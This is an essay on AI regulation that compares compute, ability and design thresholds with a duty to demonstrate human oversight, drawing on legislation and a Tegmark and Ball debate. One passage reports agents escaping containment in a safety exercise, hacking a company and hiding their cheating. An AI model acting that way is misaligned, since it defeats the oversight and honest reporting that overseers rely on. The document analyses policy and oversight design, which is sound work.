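# Regulating AI by requiring proof of human oversight instead of defining the technology

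## The proposal and the argument for it

Governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide which systems a law covers and what the developers of those systems have to do. One approach sets the coverage by a technical measure. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations pose a "systemic risk". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump later rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. A different approach would require developers to show, before they deploy a system, that their staff can detect and stop harmful behaviour.

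An official enforcing an oversight rule has to judge evidence about people and procedures, rather than check a number as under a compute rule. The evidence covers who watches the system, what they can see of it, how quickly they can step in, and whether the system actually stops. Under this duty, which can be called demonstrated oversight, the developer must present evidence that people can oversee and correct the system, and someone must be able to reject that evidence.

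### The technology in brief

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training instead of from rules written by a programmer. During training, computers run the model on huge numbers of examples or practice tasks and keep adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well. Developers measure the effort as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten million billion billion operations. Because nobody specifies the resulting behaviour in advance, developers learn what a model will do largely by testing it, and an inspector cannot determine this by reading the code.

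A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. A model that qualifies this year may be ordinary soon afterwards, but a number in a statute stays the same until legislators amend it.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, to work through a task in many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve every action when an agent takes long chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points instead, with closer checks on actions that are riskier or harder to undo. Overseers therefore need some reason to think that the actions they check include the ones that matter.

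### Scope, duty and burden of proof

Anyone drafting a law on such systems has to settle three things: its scope (which firms or systems it covers), the duty it imposes (what those firms must do), and the burden of proof (who must supply the evidence, and who loses if it is not good enough).

A law can contain both a compute threshold, which determines the models it covers, and an oversight duty, which determines what it requires. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes thresholds as an "initial filter" that identifies the models to regulate, followed by requirements on the model and on the firm's security and governance. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined the two. As quoted in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required developers, before training such a model, to have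 the means to shut it down promptly and completely.

The EU's AI Act applies its compute threshold to general-purpose models, but its main oversight provision, Article 14, applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies chiefly by their intended purpose. Article 14, as quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), requires developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. European law thus already contains a duty of human oversight, but crossing the compute threshold does not trigger it.

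The burden of proof is the least visible of the three, but it can decide the outcome. With the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, for example, a legislature could make the regulator prove that a developer's shutdown procedure fails, or make the developer prove that it works. When nobody has good evidence either way, which is common with a new technology, the same wording lets the system run if the regulator carries the burden and keeps it off the market if the developer does.

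Whoever carries the burden, a duty to demonstrate oversight needs a trigger. Without one, the developer of a spam filter would owe the same proof as the developer of a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a wider dispute over whether rules should apply to AI models or to their uses, and an oversight duty could apply to either. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, suggest asking whether a person doing the same task would warrant regulation. If so, they would presume that an AI system doing it does too. If not, they would then ask about the worst that could happen because of the AI. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes another trigger, which is how autonomously an agent operates.

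These triggers replace a number with a judgement, which creates uncertainty. A firm can estimate its training compute before it starts, but it cannot calculate what a regulator will regard as the worst case. A legislature could also keep a compute figure as a simple first filter and rely on the oversight duty for the rest, which would make the technical definition less important but not remove it.

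### The argument in five premises

The case for demonstrated oversight rests on five premises.

1. Technical definitions miss their target and age fast. Legislators worry about a model's ability to do harm, and training compute only stands in for it. Even a defence of the measure, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), describes it as simple but imprecise. The section *Defining regulated AI by computing power, ability or design* tests this premise, for compute and for the alternatives to it.

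2. What matters is whether people keep control, whatever the design. If operators notice in time that a system is doing harm, and can stop it, its size and structure hardly matter. If they cannot, a low operation count is no comfort. There is a gap here, though. A criminal who plans a cyberattack with an obedient model has that model under full control, so either the developer's oversight extends to what users do or the duty misses deliberate misuse. *What counts as meaningful human control* examines how much the idea has to include.

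3. Developers know more than regulators. They hold the training data and the test results, and they employ the people who built the system. Coglianese and Crum add that AI is developing in more directions than even the best-informed regulator could map in advance. On this view it is cheaper to make the developer produce the evidence than to have an agency reconstruct it. But the same advantage lets a firm choose which results an agency sees, and on some questions about a new model the developer is in the dark as well. *Three kinds of rule and when each fits* takes up what the gap in knowledge means for the form of a rule, and *Making the developer carry the burden of proof* what it means for the evidence.

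4. Rules that make firms manage and prove their own safety have worked where firms differ widely. Coglianese and Crum point to lower toxic air pollution in US states that adopted pollution-prevention planning laws, and to fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to adopt safety plans. They also warn that good results are never guaranteed and that some firms go through the motions. The premise joins two things that can come apart: a firm that must write a plan and follow it does not thereby have to prove that the plan works, so the success of planning laws supports a proof requirement only indirectly. The record is the subject of *What required management plans have achieved*, with a comparison in *What performance standards have achieved*. *Whether the older evidence applies to AI* considers how far it carries over.

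5. Developers can demonstrate oversight, and outsiders can judge the demonstration. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts two ways of checking. An assessor with a checklist finds out whether the overseer has had training and whether there is a stop button. An assessor who runs an experiment measures whether the oversight is effective. A firm could pass the checklist with an overseer who never catches a fault. Agents make the problem harder: *Regulating AI Agents* criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing an agent's actions is technically feasible. *How a developer could show that oversight works* tests this premise.

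The argument depends mostly on the claim that developers can demonstrate oversight. If they cannot, a strict regulator will reject every application, which amounts to a ban, while a lenient one will accept documents that change nothing about what the firm does. The complaint about technical definitions matters less than one might expect, because even if compute were an excellent way to identify which firms to regulate, there would still be a case for requiring those firms to prove oversight.

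Someone can reject technical definitions without accepting the rest of the argument. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, compares capability-based rules to locking people up because they are able to break the law. Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-founder of the software company Databricks, so he has a stake in the outcome. He treats testing before release as only a baseline, because no test can cover a tool that hasn't been invented yet, and he would base regulation on continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. Supporters of demonstrated oversight can accommodate continuous assessment by making developers renew their proof after release, but it is harder for them to accommodate Stoica's doubt about how much anyone can prove before release.

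### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal draws on four works, none of which contains all of it. Coglianese and Crum, a legal scholar and a computer scientist, prefer flexible risk management inside the firm, under continuing human oversight, to fixed rules about the technology. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, would require developers of high-risk AI to show that certain risks, including loss of control, stay below limits that a regulator sets. Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), surveyed 41 policies, found that people mostly cannot perform the oversight those policies expect of them, and concluded that agencies should have evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that a developer must show that its supervision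 is sufficient for the risk, and that merely having a human in the loop does not show this.

These authors might not endorse the combination. Green writes about government agencies and the algorithms they use, not about companies that train frontier models. Wasil and colleagues have highly capable systems in mind, so deciding who must provide proof still requires a judgement about capability. Coglianese and Crum mention regulatory approval of a firm's management plan as one of several ways to tighten supervision where the danger warrants it, not as a normal condition of going to market. Manheim and Homewood doubt that oversight or control is a viable way to reduce risk for many proposed autonomous systems.

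Max Tegmark came closest to stating the whole proposal in a late 2025 debate with Dean Ball, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Superintelligence*. Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Ball (of Ball and Ramakrishnan) is a former White House adviser on AI. He objected that a law against superintelligence would need a definition, and that any definition would also catch systems that people want, such as one that advances mathematics and science without threatening anyone. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. If plausible experts thought that a system might cause harm, its developer would have to convince independent experts, at an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA),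 that it would not. The developer of a very powerful system would also have to demonstrate that it could keep the system under control. A company that failed to convince the experts could come back later with a better case.

Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused children to be born with missing or malformed limbs. A rule against drugs that damage limbs would not stop a later drug that damages kidneys, but requiring companies to run trials and report every side effect can catch harms that legislators didn't anticipate. Tegmark described thalidomide as an American disaster, but the FDA had withheld approval, and most of the affected children were born in other countries. If anything, this correction strengthens the argument for making companies prove their products safe before selling them.

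Tegmark sets out the core of the proposal, which is a trigger without a technical definition, a duty to show control, and a burden on the developer. It would be fair to credit him with that core but not with the full argument, because his support for it differs from the five premises. He reasons from the approval of drugs, aircraft, restaurants and nuclear reactors, not from the record of rules that make firms manage their own risks, and control is only one of the standards he would set.

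Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative. He argued that aviation regulators require positive statements about an aeroplane's parts, such as that a turbine's material meets a given technical standard, and about how the manufacturer handles risk, rather than proof that the aeroplane will never crash. He saw no agreed list of such statements for a technology as general as AI. He also expected a regulator with such a broad remit to come under pressure to block systems that threaten jobs or established businesses. Ball did not oppose standards, but he expected them to develop from experience over a decade or more. Tegmark answered that learning from accidents worked well for cars but fails for any technology where even one mistake is unacceptable.

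Ball's aviation example partly supports requiring demonstrated oversight. "Our staff can stop this system" is closer to a statement about a turbine than "this system is safe" is, because testers can plant faults, count how many the staff catch, and time the shutdown. Somebody would still have to decide what score is good enough, and for which harms. Tegmark's version leaves that to the experts at the agency, who would also decide which experts are plausible and what counts as control. A law on his model would therefore avoid defining superintelligence but would have to define several other things.

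## Defining regulated AI by computing power, ability or design

The first premise is that technical definitions cover the wrong systems and go out of date. How true this is depends on the kind of definition. A legislature can define regulated AI by the number of operations used to train a model, by what the model can do, or by how its developer built it. These definitions fail in different ways, and counting operations has practical advantages that its critics tend to overlook.

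### Why proxies go wrong

Legislators can seldom measure danger directly, so they base the law on a proxy, something that tends to accompany the danger and is easier to check. A minimum driving age is a proxy for good judgement. It is over-inclusive, because it keeps some careful teenagers off the road, and under-inclusive, because it lets reckless forty-year-olds drive. People can't change their date of birth to get around the rule, but they can manipulate some other proxies. The window tax that England introduced in 1696 used the number of windows in a house as a sign of its owner's wealth, and owners bricked up windows to pay less tax while remaining as rich as before.

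Developers decide how much compute to use in training, so they can adjust it to stay under a regulatory threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a compute threshold gives developers a reason to keep models below it without making them any less dangerous.

The same threshold can be a reasonable trigger for a reporting duty and a bad basis for a ban, because the amount of error that is acceptable in a proxy depends on the consequences for those it covers. If they must file a report, covering ten harmless models creates some unnecessary paperwork, but if they face prison, covering even one is a serious injustice.

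### Computing power

Compute works as a proxy because of scaling laws. Across many models, performance improves predictably as developers add data, compute and parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A regulator who knows only how much compute a developer used can therefore roughly guess what the model can do.

For a language model of standard design, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

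operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about six operations per parameter: two (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 10 trillion tokens (10¹³) takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the European threshold of 10²⁵. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens exceeds the threshold, at 1.8 × 10²⁵. Its developer could stay below the threshold by stopping at 8 trillion tokens, for a total of 9.6 × 10²⁴, but the model would lose some performance.

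The larger model would exceed the European threshold but fall far below California's. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025 after the governor vetoed SB 1047, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). The main thresholds compare as follows.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Other conditions | Status |
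|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The European Commission can also designate models by their capabilities | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Further duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As passed by the legislature in June 2025, also a computing cost above $100 million | Signed in December 2025, on an agreement to bring the text closer to SB 53 |
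| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reporting only | Revoked |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Line for a temporary pause; the permanent ban uses a test of ability | Introduced in September 2026 |

Raising a compute threshold tenfold can greatly reduce the number of models a law covers. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds*, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10²⁶. On that count, the American reporting rule's main compute threshold of 10²⁶ covered no known model.

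A fixed compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford to exceed it, and the law comes to cover models that nobody would still call frontier. Meanwhile, developers find ways to get the same performance from less compute. If a model took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and developers learn to do it with a third of that, an equally capable successor needs only 6 × 10²⁴ and falls outside the European presumption. Raising the threshold excludes more of the ordinary models but also more of the efficient, capable ones, and lowering it does the reverse.

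Legislators know about this problem. The EU Act lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and SB 1047 would have had a state agency revise its threshold from 2027. An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would have kept up with gains in efficiency, but it would also have made coverage depend on a forecast of test results instead of a calculation of computing power. The final bill left it out.

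### Four ways to get more ability from less training

*Defending Compute Thresholds*, by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, describes four techniques that let a developer reach a given level of ability with a lower count of training compute.

The most common way to modify a trained model is fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected material that uses much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by about 2% once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute, and they recommend counting it when it exceeds 15%. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fine-tunes it with another 15%. The total is 1.035 × 10²⁵, so the model crosses the European threshold of 10²⁵ only if fine-tuning counts. The EU Act refers to cumulative compute, while the American order was unclear on this point. SB 53 expressly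 counts fine-tuning.

Counting only the larger rounds of fine-tuning would still miss some important changes to models. The paper plots three families of fine-tuned models, one of them trained further on mathematics, and in every case fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute. That much fine-tuning can considerably change a model's performance on a narrow task, such as finding flaws in software, and a regulator may be worried about just such a task.

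Developers can also reuse older models, for instance through knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, which would bring the 1.8 × 10²⁵ model in the example down to 1.8 × 10²⁴. Neither the EU Act nor the American order made clear whether the older model's compute counts if that model was below the threshold.

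Model expansion means adding parameters to a small trained model and continuing to train it, instead of training a large model from scratch. It reduces the computing power needed for training by an estimated 20% to 76%. In the same example, the total would fall to between 1.44 × 10²⁵, still above the European threshold, and about 4.3 × 10²⁴, well below it. Because this range is so wide, an official could not apply a single correction factor with much confidence.

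The last technique uses more compute for inference, the work a computer does each time it runs a finished model, without changing the training. A developer can let the model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. According to the paper, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute generally makes up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual inference compute makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

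This is expensive because the developer pays for the extra computing with every question, but pays for training only once. A company serving millions of customers would struggle to afford a hundredfold increase in running costs. But someone might pay that much for a few very valuable answers, such as a working cyberattack.

Current thresholds do not count the computing power used for inference. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU Act, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. His comparison leaves out the American state laws, but SB 53's threshold also counts only training operations. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines ability at the frontier.

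The omission matters most for models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them with as much inference compute as a determined user would buy. Once a law covers a model, evaluators can run that test, whatever brought the model into scope.

A legislature could also try to count inference compute, but this would be harder. A training run is one long computation by a customer the cloud company knows, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by other programs. Monitoring these requests closely raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not. People can also run compressed models on their own machines, without a cloud company. Ansari assessed 20 methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement for inference and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use, but he rated none of them adequate against a technically capable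 state that runs the model itself.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, but that does not mean most powerful models avoid regulation. Distillation requires an existing model to imitate, and heavy inference costs money with every use. A company that wants the best model on the market has good reason to combine these techniques with a very large training run, which would put the model over the threshold anyway. The capable models that stay below the threshold are more likely to be a generation behind or specialised. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm they could do.

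### Ability

Lawmakers concerned about what AI systems can do could define regulated AI by ability. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a wide range of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

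Models already on sale nearly meet that definition, and arguably do meet it. A commercial chatbot in 2026 can translate between dozens of languages, write working software, summarise a contract and solve university-level mathematics problems. It does each of these at least as well as a typical adult, and together they cover a fairly broad range of tasks. Many products would fall outside the ban if "human" meant the best specialist in each field, but the summary leaves this unspecified. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) likewise argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would prohibit.

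The sponsors don't seem to want to ban today's chatbots. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology.

The bill's wording may be narrower than its summary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, paraphrases the text as covering a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses a narrower definition of superintelligence, limiting it to AI that is smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

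Suppose an official list has 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats people at 40, equals them at 20 and does worse at the other 40. The summary's wording would probably ban the model because it matches or exceeds people at 60 tasks, but the wording in Stan's paraphrase would not, because it beats them at fewer than half. A test that required superiority at every task would also permit it, along with a model that beat people at 99 of the tasks, including hacking and weapons design, but was still bad at one.

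Somebody would also have to write the list of domains for an ability test. Mathematics could count as one domain or as twenty, and that choice could decide whether a product is legal. Developers would then have an incentive to leave a model weak in enough of the listed domains, so an ability test can also be gamed.

The wording on easy modification makes evasion harder, since a developer could not rely on a weakness that a little fine-tuning would remove. But it also makes the developer answerable for changes that others might discover later, and nobody can test every possible modification before release.

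The bill's alternative definition covers AI capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This is much closer to what people fear, but no tester can safely check for the whole ability. Testers can measure parts of it, such as skill at hacking, and then someone has to judge what the results show about the whole. "Undermining" is also vague enough to include a well-made disinformation campaign.

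According to Roll Call, the bill would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is milder than a prohibition. The official interpretation matters because some current systems probably qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders' announcement of the bill referred to an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. If that counts as deception, systems with that precursor characteristic already exist. Even a model with no such history can write a convincing fraudulent email on request.

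Weapons assistance is the most workable item on the list. Researchers can give one group of people access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. Narrower ability definitions seem to work better. But a model can't be tested until it exists, and a weak result can mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

The EU Act combines the two approaches. Its legal category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which officials can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category, but the Commission can also designate an unusually capable model below that threshold. This answers much of the complaint that a compute threshold misses some capable models, provided that somebody notices such a model and tests it.

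### Design

A law could also define regulated AI by how systems work or how developers train them. These definitions go out of date fastest because developers change their designs to compete. A measure of computing power applies to any training method, and a definition based on ability can still apply after the method changes completely. A law that names a method stops applying when the industry moves to a better one, which may well be more powerful.

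Parameter counts are an example of this. In 2024, a group of Chinese scholars proposed a draft AI law that would have considered parameter count, compute and scale of use in deciding which models to regulate. Size was once a fair guide to a model's power, but many developers now build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time takes about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than the ordinary 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, which has a tenth as many parameters. If training compute is a guide to power, a size limit that covered only one of the two would cover the less powerful model.

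A definition based on a model's internal design would also leave out the surrounding software, which can provide much of a system's ability. Ansari points out that a model with modest ability of its own can become a powerful agent when a developer connects it to tools and a lasting memory and lets it work in a loop.

The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model shows how drafters can mention design without depending on it. The definition requires generality and competence at a wide range of tasks. It also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", which means that the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without people labelling the answers. The word "including" introduces this method as an example rather than a condition, so the definition would still apply if developers stopped using it.

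### The case for a precise line

Compute thresholds are easy to apply, and a firm can find out whether it is covered before it spends the money. Officials can check the figure against records of chips and running time, many of which cloud companies hold. The thresholds also exempt almost every small developer. Schwab and colleagues treat two companies as borderline, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada. Both train general-purpose models, and both fall below California's threshold. That finding relies on outside estimates of their compute, though, and such figures are less reliable without access to the companies' records.

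The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, calls training compute the most attractive of the measures based on development cost, but says it is best combined with other measures for most purposes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes common accounting rules to close loopholes and avoid discouraging developers from spending compute on safety work. Ansari, despite his criticism, also keeps thresholds to pick out models for closer attention. None of these works treats compute as a sufficient test of danger, so the premise is partly aimed at a position that few defenders of the measure hold.

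A more general argument for precision comes from law rather than engineering. *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a post by a lawyer on the forum LessWrong, criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across all kinds of task) that define it as whatever could lead to human extinction. A ban has to work before the harm, but under that definition a prosecutor could not show that a company had broken the law until the disaster had happened, when enforcement would be pointless. The post uses nuclear treaties as its model, because they restrict specific materials and activities that come before a weapon. An AI ban would need an equally exact list of forbidden precursors.

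The same author dismisses compute caps as blunt proxies that company lawyers would learn to work around. This is an argument for defining dangerous abilities precisely, which the Sanders and Casar list of precursors seems to attempt. The nuclear comparison makes the list look more precise than it is, because inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and measure its enrichment, but there is no comparable unit for the ability to deceive.

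Experience outside the leading AI countries gives the lawyer's argument some support. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Prohibitions covered uses of a system almost four times as often as its capabilities, so that enforcement, in their words, "waits on harm". Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample had a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models. The missing definitions may not be the cause, because the sample consists of places without a frontier developer of their own, and a government has less reason to write duties for companies it does not host.

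The lawyer's objection also applies to a requirement to demonstrate oversight, since "people can effectively oversee this system" is hardly more exact than "this system is superintelligent". But a company that must submit evidence before release finds out what the vague term means when the regulator accepts or rejects that evidence, whereas under a criminal ban it finds out when prosecutors charge it. A wrong guess about the evidence usually just delays the release, so vagueness in the duty is easier to tolerate. Vagueness about which systems the duty covers is still a problem, because a company has to know whether it must submit anything.

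### Scope by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could apply to the companies at the frontier rather than to models judged dangerous. It could identify those companies by something like their yearly spending on AI research and development. Financial regulation similarly places extra duties on the largest banks, whatever mix of loans and securities each holds.

Company scope handles several of the problems above well. A laboratory that spends billions stays in scope whether it trains one enormous model, distils ten small ones or moves its budget from training to inference. To get out, it would have to cut its research and fall behind its competitors, which discourages evasion. Company scope also covers risks that don't come from any single released model, such as those from how a firm uses its most advanced systems internally and how well it protects them from theft.

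SB 53 uses revenue to identify the developers with the heaviest duties. That measure would miss a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold nothing, while a measure of spending would include it. A firm might also move its research into a subsidiary, so SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

The main weakness of company scope is that it misses small companies with powerful models. A team that fine-tunes or distils someone else's published leading model may spend very little and so fall outside the rules. The California report was sceptical of general developer-level thresholds for similar reasons, since a company's size is a poor guide to the risk of what it builds. Missing these companies may be tolerable if dangerous abilities take years to spread from the largest firms to everyone else, because regulating the largest firms gives governments time to prepare.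 If the abilities spread within months, the law will continually fail to cover companies that have them.

American drafters have mostly combined the two kinds of scope. SB 53 uses compute to define a frontier model and revenue to identify large developers. A House discussion draft similarly defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" separately, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office.

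The company is in some ways the natural unit for an oversight duty, since it employs and trains the staff who watch a system and gives them the authority to shut it down. But the largest AI companies also make spam filters and spelling checkers, so the regulator would still have to choose which systems should require proof of oversight. A rough threshold for computing power, with the authority to add unusually capable models that fall below it, is one of the easier ways to begin.

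## Three kinds of rule and when each fits

Once a legislature has decided which developers a law covers, it has to choose what kind of duty to impose on them. Most of the thinking about this choice comes from older fields such as food, chemicals and pollution. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A regulator can step in at the planning stage, the acting stage or the output stage, when the firm's activity affects other people.

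### One tank under three rules

A factory might store a toxic liquid in a pressurised tank. Its neighbours are at risk from small leaks, which happen fairly often, and from a rupture, which will probably never happen but could kill hundreds of people.

A technology-based rule intervenes at the acting stage by prescribing equipment or steps. For example, a firm must fit a certain type of relief valve to its tanks and inspect the welds every six months. An inspector can check both with a list. But the valve may be wrong for an unusual tank, and the firm has little reason to look for a better one.

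A performance-based rule intervenes at the output stage by setting a result that the firm must achieve. For example, a rule might say that a tank may lose no more than two kilograms of vapour a year. The firm can meet that limit with better seals, lower pressure or a different liquid, but the rule works only if someone can measure the vapour.

A management-based rule intervenes at the planning stage. The firm must work out how its own tank could fail, write a plan to prevent each failure, and revise the plan when something changes. American law on chemical accidents, for example, requires plant managers to inventory their hazardous chemicals, develop scenarios of catastrophic accidents, and write and carry out a prevention plan (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*).

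A management-based rule is attractive because the people who know the tank decide how to make it safe. They may find cheaper precautions than an official would, and they are more likely to accept rules that their own firm wrote. However, Coglianese and Lazer assume that while firms generally know better than the government how to reduce harm, they have too little reason to spend money on it or to reveal what they know.

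### Two conditions

Any of the three types of rule would work if officials could research and enforce rules at no cost. Because they can't, Coglianese and Lazer base the choice on two conditions.

The first is how cheaply the regulator can measure results. Direct measurement isn't always necessary. For example, officials can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns.

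The second is how much firms differ. An industry counts as uniform only if most firms operate in similar ways and their technology changes little.

| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator can measure results cheaply** | Technology-based or performance-based | Performance-based |
| **Regulator cannot measure results cheaply** | Technology-based | Management-based |

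The tank's row depends on which danger the regulator has in mind, because leaks can be measured but ruptures are too rare. Suppose officials want the chance of a rupture to be below 1 in 10,000 per tank per year. To establish this with 95% confidence from accident records alone, they would need about 30,000 tank-years without a rupture, such as a thousand identical tanks watched for thirty years. If the tanks also differ from factory to factory, the rupture risk belongs in the bottom right cell.

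University and industrial laboratories are a real example of this. Coglianese and Nash point out that laboratories produce many different wastes from constantly changing experiments, so regulators would need an enormous amount of detailed information to write uniform rules. It may be better to require each laboratory to manage the hazards it creates.

The table shows which rules are feasible, but a feasible rule may not work. Coglianese and Lazer describe the benefits in the bottom right cell as only potential, because they depend on whether the regulator can make firms plan seriously and follow their plans. A management-based rule may also be worth having in the other cells if good management reduces harm more than the available equipment does.

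### Designing a management-based rule

The firm writes the plan under any management-based rule, but the law may or may not require the firm to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this choice with a simple model. Let C be the cost of planning, M the firm's own gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and E(M) the gain it expects before it has done the planning. Without regulation, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M turns out to be greater than zero. The regulator can change these decisions with two penalties, P₁ for not planning and P₂ for planning but not following through. Each is an expected value, so it depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the fine. The conditions become:

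plan if E(M) − C > −P₁

carry out the plan if M > −P₂

Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Then E(M) is $100,000, and the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a $2 million safety measure that the regulator would force the firm to adopt, E(M) falls to $100,000 − $200,000 = −$100,000, and the firm is better off not planning.

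A law that requires firms to carry out any plans they write, but not to write them, can therefore discourage planning. It also gives firms a reason to hide what they find. An AI developer has similar incentives if testing might reveal a fault that would delay a profitable release. Coglianese and Lazer think the law usually has to require firms both to plan and to carry out their plans.

Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must study how they could use less and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but they need not follow it. Requiring only a plan makes sense where firms would save money by using fewer chemicals but haven't looked into it, though it would make little sense for a precaution that costs the firm money and mainly benefits other people.

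Drafters must also decide how detailed the planning requirements should be. The Massachusetts statute tells firms to evaluate "appropriate" technologies, while the federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdown. If the requirements are vague, inspectors can't apply them consistently, and an inspector who is too friendly with a firm can interpret them in its favour. If they are very detailed, the firm loses the freedom that justified a management-based rule. Some agencies compromise by keeping the binding rule general and publishing detailed, non-binding guidance, although firms may come to treat the guidance as compulsory.

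The regulator can approve each plan before the firm acts on it, keep plans on file without approving them, or examine them later, during an inspection or after an accident. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance and the United States did not, apparently because the American regulator had fewer resources. According to Coglianese and Lazer, early involvement is more useful when officials struggle to specify a good plan beforehand.

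That is true of advanced AI, and the usual objection to advance approval is weaker there. The two American programmes on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 and more than 15,000 facilities, but only a few companies train frontier models. Finding qualified officials would probably be harder than finding time to review the plans.

Someone then has to check that the firm follows its plan. An occasional visit can confirm that a plant has installed new refrigeration equipment. It won't show whether workers clean the surfaces every day, because they may do so only when an inspector is there. Much of AI oversight is more like the cleaning. An inspector can easily confirm that a company has a monitoring room, but not that the person on the night shift reads the alerts.

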